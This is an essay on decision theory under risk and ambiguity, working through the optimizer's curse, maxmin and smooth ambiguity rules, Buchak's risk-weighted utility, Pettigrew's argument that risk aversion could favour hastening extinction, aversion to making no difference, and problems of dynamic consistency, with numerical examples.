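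A small chance that a high-stakes view is right can favour caution as well as boldness. If a policy would make the next century richer but raise the risk of extinction by 1 per cent, the linear view may be the main reason to reject it, since on that view more of the possible future is at stake. Doubt about how bad suffering is can also add caution. MacAskill estimates that, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, suffering should count for perhaps 4 to 10 times as much as comparable happiness. This weighting makes the value function bend downward at zero. If suffering counts 4 times as much, the agent should accept a gamble between equal amounts of happiness and suffering only if the chance of happiness is above 80 per cent.

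### The optimizer's curse

Deep uncertainty can give an agent a reason for caution even if her value function is linear. Estimates of policies' value contain errors, and the policy with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased.

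The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options the shortfall would be about 1.5. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of the original paper's other numbers, confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) finds the same pattern in everyday life, such as in online purchases that turn out worse than the buyer hoped.

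The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. Suppose reforms of some kind have values that average 0 with a variance of 1, and both these values and the errors in estimating them follow bell curves. If an estimate has an error variance of v, the expected value of the reform is

estimate × 1/(1 + v).

Analysts estimate the value of one reform at 2, with an error variance of 1, and of a second at 3, with an error variance of 4. Adjusted for this error, the expected values are 2 × ½ = 1.0 and 3 × ⅕ = 0.6. The agent should choose the better-understood reform, although its estimate is lower. The second reform would need an estimate above 5 to have the higher expected value.

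All these figures are amounts of value, so curvature has no effect, and the agent ignores the uncertainty that remains after the adjustment. The reasoning resembles Huemer's argument that large reforms should on average move a prosperous society towards the human norm. In both cases, a promising forecast counts for less the weaker the evidence behind it.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, shrinking them doesn't change their order. It may still change the choice if one option is the status quo and its value is well known. Suppose the status quo is certain to be worth 1.2. The better-understood reform has an estimated value of 2, but its expected value after shrinking is 1.0, so the agent should keep the status quo.

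This caution has limits. If the estimates were −2 and −3, with the same error variances, the adjusted values would be −1.0 and −0.6, and the agent should choose the reform she understands less well. When every option looks worse than usual, the poorer the evidence about an option, the further its expected value rises above its estimate. The choice also depends on the prior. If the second reform belonged to a class whose values had a variance of 10, its estimate of 3 would shrink only to about 2.1, and the agent should choose it.

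Organisations that run many similar tests can learn their priors from the results. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta. A government considering a new constitution has far fewer comparable cases, and critics and supporters may disagree about which ones count. Someone could then defend almost any degree of caution by choosing a suitable prior, so she also needs to defend the prior.

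### Outcomes nobody has listed

So far the agent has known what might happen, but not how likely each outcome was. Some policies have effects that nobody thought of beforehand. She can add "something else" to her list of outcomes, but she then needs a probability and an average value for it.

The liberal can use past reforms to estimate the chance of an outcome that nobody has listed. Suppose that 3 out of 20 earlier reforms led to such outcomes, so she gives "something else" a 15 per cent chance. The listed outcomes of a new reform are worth 96 on average, and the status quo is worth 91. The reform is then better if the unlisted outcomes are worth more than about 63 on average. She may be able to judge whether that is likely without describing any of them.

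The status quo can bring surprises too. If it also has a 15 per cent chance of an unlisted outcome, with the same average value, the surprises cancel out and the reform is better. The reason for caution is therefore the reform's extra chance of a surprise, together with evidence that surprises are usually bad. Some surprises are very good, however. Heal and Millner describe how a heat-resistant enzyme from the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* made it possible to copy tiny samples of DNA for medical and forensic tests. Few people a century ago would have listed this among the benefits of protecting hot springs.

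Concavity helps little here. It makes a wider spread of outcomes worth less along an axis such as the size of a harvest or the role of the state, but an outcome that nobody has imagined has no known position on any axis. If the liberal gives "something else" a low value simply because the unknown worries her, she has assumed the caution rather than derived it, as she would by drawing a concave curve to match her own reluctance to gamble.

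Past frequencies are also least reliable for the surprises that matter most. An agent can use a record of 20 reforms to estimate how often ordinary side effects occur, but she can't estimate how often a new technology ends civilisation this way, because no society would survive to record such a case. She can reasonably treat the unlisted outcomes of a school reform as one more item with a rough probability and value, but for a technology unlike any before it, both numbers may be little more than inventions, and the result of the calculation may depend on them. She can still maximise expected value using invented numbers, or she can look for a rule that doesn't need them.

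## What do decision rules with caution built in recommend?

Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes or to doubtful probabilities. An agent who follows one of them can be cautious even if her value function is a straight line.

Suppose the village council values every sack of grain equally. Its old seed yields 60 sacks whatever the weather, while a new seed yields 120 sacks in a wet summer and 20 in a dry one. One forecaster puts the chance of a wet summer at 20 per cent and another at 80 per cent. If the council maximises expected value and trusts both forecasters equally, it averages their forecasts to 50 per cent, expects 70 sacks from the new seed, and sows it.

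### Planning for the worst forecast

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that she considers plausible, and she scores each policy by its lowest expected value over that set:

min E_p[V], taken over every p in C.

The new seed has an expected value of 40 under the gloomy forecast and 100 under the hopeful one. Its score is the lower of the two, 40, so the council keeps the old seed. The caution comes from taking the minimum, which makes the council act as if the gloomier forecaster were certainly right. The rule uses the worst forecast, not the worst outcome. If both forecasters put the chance at 50 per cent, the new seed would score 70, the same as it would for an expected-value maximiser.

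The score therefore depends heavily on which forecasters are in the set. Adding a third who puts the chance of a wet summer at 5 per cent would lower it to 25, however poor her record. A less cautious version of the rule, called α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With the original two forecasters and a weight of 0.6 on the lowest value, the new seed scores 64 and the council sows it, but it wouldn't if that weight were above two-thirds.

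### A curve over expected values

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses all the forecasts. The agent gives each forecast i a probability π_i of being right, applies a function φ to the expected value under that forecast, and averages the results:

Σ π_i × φ(E_i[V]).

If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. If φ is concave, disagreement among the forecasts about expected value lowers the score, by Jensen's inequality. With φ(m) = −1/m, the new seed is as good as a sure 57 sacks, so the council keeps the old seed. With φ(m) = √m, the new seed is as good as a sure 67 sacks, so the council sows it.

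Aygün, Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes*, define ambiguity aversion without assuming a particular model. An ambiguity-averse agent who has no reason to tell several states of the world apart would rather lose some utility in a state where she is doing well than lose the same amount in one where she is doing badly. They show that in the smooth model this attitude is equivalent to a concave φ, and that anyone who follows maxmin has it.

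### Keeping the status quo unless the case is clear

Truman Bewley's rule treats the status quo differently from its rivals. An agent gives up the status quo g for an alternative f only if f has the higher expected value under every distribution in her set:

E_p[V(f)] > E_p[V(g)] for every p in C.

A council keeps whichever seed it already sows, because the new seed does worse under the gloomy forecast and the old seed does worse under the hopeful one. This rule is closer than concavity to the disposition that Brennan and Hamlin described, because it favours whatever is already in place.

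Echenique, Pomatto and Vinson (2021), in *Twofold Conservatism in Choice under Uncertainty*, study a stricter rule. The alternative must be better than the status quo even when the agent judges the alternative by its worst forecast and the status quo by its best:

min E_p[V(f)] > max E_p[V(g)].

The minimum and the maximum may use different sets of distributions, but this example uses the same set for both. Suppose the council already sows the new seed, and a merchant offers an improved strain that yields 10 more sacks in every kind of summer. Under Bewley's rule the council accepts. Under twofold conservatism it refuses, because the improved strain is worth 50 on the gloomy forecast and the present one is worth 100 on the hopeful forecast. It would accept only if the improvement exceeded 60 sacks.

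Echenique and his co-authors have in mind an agent who knows the range of results each option can bring but not how those results depend on the state of the world. The Romans, for example, added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about microbes. Echenique and his co-authors prove that if a twofold conservative always accepts an option that is better in every state, she is an expected-utility maximiser. Their rule may describe how confused or busy people choose, but it is hard to recommend to a consequentialist who can see that the improved strain is better whatever the weather.

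### Giving less weight to the upside

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can produce caution even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. With values ordered from v₁, the worst, to vₙ, the best, the score is

v₁ + r(p₂)(v₂ − v₁) + … + r(pₙ)(vₙ − vₙ₋₁),

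where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least vᵢ. The risk function r starts at r(0) = 0 and ends at r(1) = 1. If r is a straight line, the score is the expected value. If r is convex, as r(p) = p² is, improvements that are unlikely to arrive count for less than their probability.

If the agreed chance of a wet summer is 50 per cent, the new seed scores 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 45, so the council keeps the old seed. An agent who decides this way is averse to spread in value itself, so she rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis.

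For each rule that produces a score, the table gives the guaranteed number of sacks that is as good as the new seed. In the right-hand column, the expected-value and risk-weighted rules use the average of the two forecasts.

| Rule | Chance of a wet summer agreed at 50% | One forecast of 20%, one of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 70 | 70 |
| Maxmin | 70 | 40 |
| Smooth, φ(m) = −1/m | 70 | 57 |
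| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 45 | 45 |

Maxmin and the smooth model make an agent cautious when the odds are in doubt, while Buchak's rule can make an agent cautious even when the odds are known. An agent can combine the two kinds of caution, for instance by calculating an option's risk-weighted score under each forecast and judging the option by the lowest score.

Both kinds can lead a donor to divide her money. Suppose she has $200 to give to two charities, each with an equal chance of doing 1 or 2 units of good per $100. An expected-value maximiser doesn't care how she divides it. With r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity scores 2.5. Dividing the money equally scores about 2.6 if the charities succeed independently, and 3 if exactly one of them is bound to succeed, as could happen if they back opposing theories of what causes a disease.

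Under maxmin, dividing the money helps only if the unknown probabilities constrain each other. If each charity's chance of success lies between 20 and 80 per cent, giving everything to one guarantees an expected value of 2.4. Dividing the money also guarantees 2.4 if both chances could be 20 per cent at once, but it guarantees 3 if the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

### A case for cautious policy

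The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends this sort of caution for governments that can't assign precise probabilities. He allows governments to maximise expected value when they know the probabilities.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, rival models gave estimates of deaths that differed by several orders of magnitude, and choosing one precise probability would have gone beyond what anyone knew. He argues that rationality doesn't require such precision, so a policymaker may use a range of probabilities, which gives her a range of expected values for each policy. She may then give more weight to the lower end of that range.

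In his example, two young people will become severely disabled without treatment. A cure gives a lifetime well-being of 80 and a failure leaves it at 30. An established treatment has a 50 per cent chance of curing both patients and otherwise cures neither, so each has an expected well-being of 55. A new treatment also cures both or neither, but its chance of success is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent, so the expected well-being is between 40 and 70. With a weight of 0.6 on the lower figure and 0.4 on the higher, the new treatment is worth 52. A health official may therefore choose the established treatment even if it lowers each patient's well-being by up to 3 units.

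Voorhoeve adds that officials should respect citizens' reasonable attitudes. In experiments, many people dislike unknown odds, many others are indifferent to them, and few seek them, so mild aversion is a fair compromise. Mild aversion would justify spending more to prevent deaths from a new pandemic than to prevent the same expected number of deaths from traffic accidents.

Caution also counts against risks that people share. Suppose another new treatment is sure to cure exactly one of the two patients, and nobody knows the odds for either. Each patient's prospects are as uncertain as before, but the total is always 110, whereas a treatment that cures both or neither brings either 160 or 60. Voorhoeve's egalitarian view counts the inequality against the treatment that cures only one, but his caution favours it because the total is certain. His caution also leads him to think governments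 should prepare for collective setbacks whose odds they can't estimate, as Mexico does when it insures its oil revenue against a fall in price.

An expected-value maximiser can accept all the evidence about imprecision and still object to giving up 3 units for the established treatment. If she averages the range, both treatments are worth 55, so she loses the 3 units and gains nothing. If a health service makes hundreds of unrelated choices of this kind, its good and bad surprises will probably cancel out, while these losses add up. Voorhoeve's case is stronger when a government makes a single choice that affects everyone at once.

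### When a liking for simple stories favours safety

Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, ask what happens when an agent who fears that her model is wrong also prefers simple explanations of how things could go wrong. For each action, she imagines an opponent who chooses a probability distribution p to minimise

E_p[V] + R(p‖q)/λ + μH(p).

Here q is her own model of the action's outcomes. R measures how far p departs from q, and H, the entropy, measures how spread out p is. A larger λ means she trusts her model less. A larger μ means the opponent must use a simpler p, with most of the probability on a few outcomes.

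Pessimism about a risky action needs only a simple story, in which the bad outcome happens. No such story makes a constant payoff look worse. Suppose the risky action pays 1 with a probability of 70 per cent and 0 otherwise, and the safe action always pays 0.57. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, the risky action scores 0.584 and she chooses it. With μ = 0.9, the risky action scores 1.18 and the safe one 1.19, so she switches. (The penalties are part of the scores, so only scores with the same μ are comparable.)

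Fudenberg and Mudekereza also study repeated choices. They imagine a central bank that lets its currency float while its model works well, switches to a fixed exchange rate after a bad forecast, and is tempted to float the currency again once things are calm. In their model with one safe and one risky action, a strong enough preference for simplicity ends this cycle, and the bank settles on one policy.

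However, the tilt towards safety depends on good and bad conditions being equally likely under the safe action. The safe action pays the same in both, but the spread of probability across them raises its score as μ grows. If good conditions had a probability of 99 per cent under the safe action, its score at μ = 0.9 would be only about 0.58, and the agent would choose the risky action by a wide margin. Anyone who uses the rule to argue for caution therefore has to defend the list of background outcomes as well as the preference for simplicity.

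### When caution favours extinction

In all these examples the safe option is modest and familiar. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a case where the option with the least spread is the end of humanity. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
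| A billion years of extraordinary happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower or raise the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Lowering it adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation, so a total utilitarian who maximises expected value should do so.

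Now suppose she uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5, under which a coin toss between 100 units and nothing is worth about 35 units for certain. The happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, and the miserable one, though a hundred times less likely, gets about 15 in 100 million. The prospect of humanity's survival then has a negative score, so she should prefer to raise the risk of extinction.

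The argument assumes that consequentialism determines which outcomes are best but not how to choose under uncertainty, and that Buchak's rule is the right way to choose. It also assumes that the donor applies her own attitude to risk to moral value, which is total happiness minus total suffering. Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who don't mind risk. He thinks that when a choice could harm others, we should use a blend of their attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the more cautious. For example, if three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back from a dangerous slope, their leader should turn back even though the other five would go on. Most people are averse to risk, so on this view every donor should choose as a risk-averse person would.

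Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion and says he doesn't know what to make of it. He wants people to think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral decisions.

The result holds under some changes to the numbers, such as a much higher risk of extinction. It would also still hold for r(p) = p^1.5 if art and knowledge made the happy future 2.5 times as valuable. But with the same risk function, it fails if the chance of a billion years of misery is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. It also fails for a mildly cautious donor if she can improve the quality of the future as well as its chance of happening.

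Critics also question whether other people's attitudes to risk can create a duty for everyone. A total utilitarian cares about others' happiness and suffering, but it isn't clear why she should also copy their attitudes to risk, since she wouldn't change her mind about what is good just because a friend disagreed. He replies that attitudes to risk are more like personal preferences than beliefs about facts, so she can't dismiss them as mistakes. That explains why they deserve respect when people choose for themselves, but it doesn't show that a utilitarian must build them into her own rule.

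The claim to choose on people's behalf faces a further difficulty. Suppose Anna and Ben both follow Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². One policy gives each of them a well-being of 3. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Each scores the second policy at 2.5 and prefers the first. But the second policy always has the higher total, 10 against 6, so someone who applies Buchak's rule to total well-being chooses the second, even though Anna and Ben both prefer the first. Pettigrew accepts that his approach can override unanimous preferences, and points out that maximising expected total well-being can do so too.

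I think the strongest objection is to the rule itself. People adopt Buchak's rule largely because it fits ordinary judgements about risk, but almost nobody would judge it right to end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future. Expected-value maximisation also has consequences that people find absurd, such as accepting the fanatical gambles, but its defenders rely less on ordinary judgements.

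### Wanting to make a difference

A donor might be averse to the possibility that her own gift does nothing or does harm, which is different from being averse to a bad world. The philosophers Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* that this attitude can conflict with benevolence.

Suppose a drought and a wet year are equally likely, and without help each family in a village will have a well-being of 0 in a drought and 10 in a wet year. Food parcels would add 4 in either case. Switching to drought-resistant crops would leave each family at 15 in a drought and 5 in a wet year.

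| Well-being of each family | Drought | Wet year |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 10 |
| Food parcels | 4 | 14 |
| Drought-resistant crops | 15 | 5 |

Each family has an even chance of ending up with 4 or 14 with the parcels, and 5 or 15 with the crops. The crops are better however much the family dislikes risk. But a donor who looks at her own effect sees that the parcels give a sure gain of 4, while the crops give an even chance of a gain of 15 or a loss of 5. If she applies Buchak's rule to these differences with r(p) = p², the parcels score 4 and the crops score 0, so she chooses the parcels even though the crops give every family better prospects.

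The same attitude can lead a group of donors to save fewer people. Suppose 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1 per cent chance of saving 200. If they are averse enough to making no difference, each takes the sure option and together they save 10,000 people. If they all gambled, they would save about 20,000, and the chance of saving fewer than 10,000 would be less than one in a million. Someone who cares how many people live has no reason to care whose gambles succeed.

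### How the kind of risk aversion changes priorities

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares how three kinds of aversion affect spending: aversion to the worst states of the world, to making no difference or doing harm, and to unclear probabilities. The research organisation modelled charities that prevent malaria, improve the lives of hens and shrimp, or reduce existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future).

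One analysis used Buchak's rule to represent caution about the worst states of the world. It found that if work on existential risk has effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years, that work is between 5 and about 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best options, both under this rule and under expected-value maximisation. If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the work is about as cost-effective as campaigns against cages for hens.

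Aversion to making no difference had the opposite effect. Even a small amount made the riskier existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing, because they would probably prevent no catastrophe and might cause one. A donor who is neutral about risk would give up saving 10 people for certain in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. On one of the models, a donor who would do so only for at least a 3 per cent chance is cautious enough to rule out every existential-risk project in the study. Aversion to unclear probabilities also counted heavily against the riskier projects. Safer ones did well if they had a good chance of having an effect and little chance of backfiring.

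The campaigns for hens did well under nearly every kind and degree of risk aversion. Hens can very likely suffer, billions of them live in cages, and there is evidence that the campaigns work. It is less certain that shrimp can suffer. Someone who fears the worst gives extra weight to the chance that shrimp suffer greatly, while someone who fears wasting her money gives extra weight to the chance that they feel nothing.

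These rankings depend on the inputs, as Rethink Priorities stresses, and on which disasters its model includes. The model's bad states combine suffering hens, suffering shrimp and the loss of humanity's future, but none is a billion years of human misery. That helps explain why giving extra weight to the worst outcomes supports preventing extinction in this model and hastening it in Pettigrew's, although both use Buchak's rule.

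### Broken plans and unwelcome information

Expected-value maximisers object more generally that agents with caution built into their rules fail to carry out their own plans and will pay to avoid information.

Suppose a third of the patients with a certain fever have strain R. The rest have strain B or strain Y, in unknown proportions. One drug cures R and another cures B, but a patient can take only one of them. Patients with Y recover without treatment. If patients receive the drug for B, exactly two-thirds recover, namely those with B or Y. If they receive the drug for R, those with R or Y recover, which could be as few as a third of patients. A doctor who follows maxmin therefore plans to give the drug for B.

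Now suppose a free, accurate test shows whether a patient has Y. If a patient does not have it, his chance of having R is between one-third and 1, and his chance of having B is between 0 and two-thirds. By the same rule, the doctor now gives the drug for R. But if she does this for everyone without Y, she guarantees recovery for only a third of all patients. If she foresees this, she will refuse the test. An expected-value maximiser never has such a reason to refuse free information, since she can always ignore it.

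Buchak's rule has a similar problem even when the probabilities are known. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² has an even chance of winning 100. If she doesn't win, she can take either 30 for certain or a fair coin toss for another chance at 100. Before she learns whether she has won, planning to toss the coin scores 56 and planning to take the 30 scores 47.5. If she then learns that she hasn't won, the toss scores 25, so she takes the 30. She would therefore give up some value to have to choose before learning whether she had won.

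Some defenders reply that a rational agent should choose the best plan at the start and then stick to it. The doctor would then give the drug for B to everyone who tests negative for Y, and the test would do no harm. But she must sometimes act against her own rule as it applies at the time.

Others accept that she may refuse the test. Even if it costs no money, the test has a drawback if she knows she will use the result badly by her present standards. An expected-value maximiser will answer that this drawback comes from her decision rule rather than from the test.

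Restricting the set of probabilities can also make plans and later choices agree, as the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003. The doctor would then have to treat the share of patients with Y and the share of the others with R as if they could vary separately. Her set would include distributions in which every patient has R, so she would give the drug for R from the start. This is consistent, but it ignores the one thing she was sure of, that only a third of patients have R.

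Voorhoeve replies that no rule satisfies every attractive principle. We would like to avoid inventing probabilities, to be allowed some caution when we lack them, and to choose consistently over time. Reasonable people can disagree about which of these to give up. I think this is a fair defence of people making their own choices. A consequentialist has more reason to insist on consistency, because she cares about the results of her whole series of choices. If she adopts one of these rules anyway, the best remedy is to commit to a plan, which a government can sometimes do by passing a law.

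### Tossing a coin as a compromise

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, interprets some departures from expected value differently, seeing concavity over lotteries as a capacity for compromise.

A lottery here is any option that brings outcomes with known probabilities. Let U be an agent's score for lotteries. It is concave over them if

U(half A, half B) ≥ ½U(A) + ½U(B),

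where "half A, half B" means tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. For an expected-value maximiser the two sides are always equal, even if her V is sharply concave over outcomes. The council with the square-root function dislikes variation in its harvest, but it never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to both of them.

An agent whose U is strictly concave may prefer a coin toss between two options to either option. Suppose Anna and Ben must choose where to live. The coast would give Anna a well-being of 9 and Ben 1, and the mountains would give them the reverse. If they score each option by the square root of the product of their expected well-beings, either place scores 3. A coin toss gives each of them an expected 5, so it scores 5. They prefer the toss because it gives each of them a fair share of the chances, not because they are timid about outcomes.

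An agent who follows maxmin can also gain from a coin toss. If another new seed yields 20 sacks in a wet summer and 120 in a dry one, then each new seed has an expected yield of at least 40 sacks under either of the council's forecasts. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected 70 sacks whatever the weather. The toss raises the guaranteed minimum because each forecast favours a different seed.

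The cautious version of Buchak's rule, by contrast, can score a coin toss between two equally good options below either option. With r(p) = p², 25 sacks for certain and a fair toss between 0 and 100 both score 25, but tossing a coin to decide which of the two to take scores only about 19. Caution about bad outcomes is therefore separate from willingness to settle a dispute by lot.

Compromise by lottery has the same problem with plans as the other rules. After the coin toss selects the coast, Anna and Ben's formula scores the coast at 3 and another toss at 5, so it recommends tossing again. They will keep tossing forever unless they agree beforehand to accept the first result.
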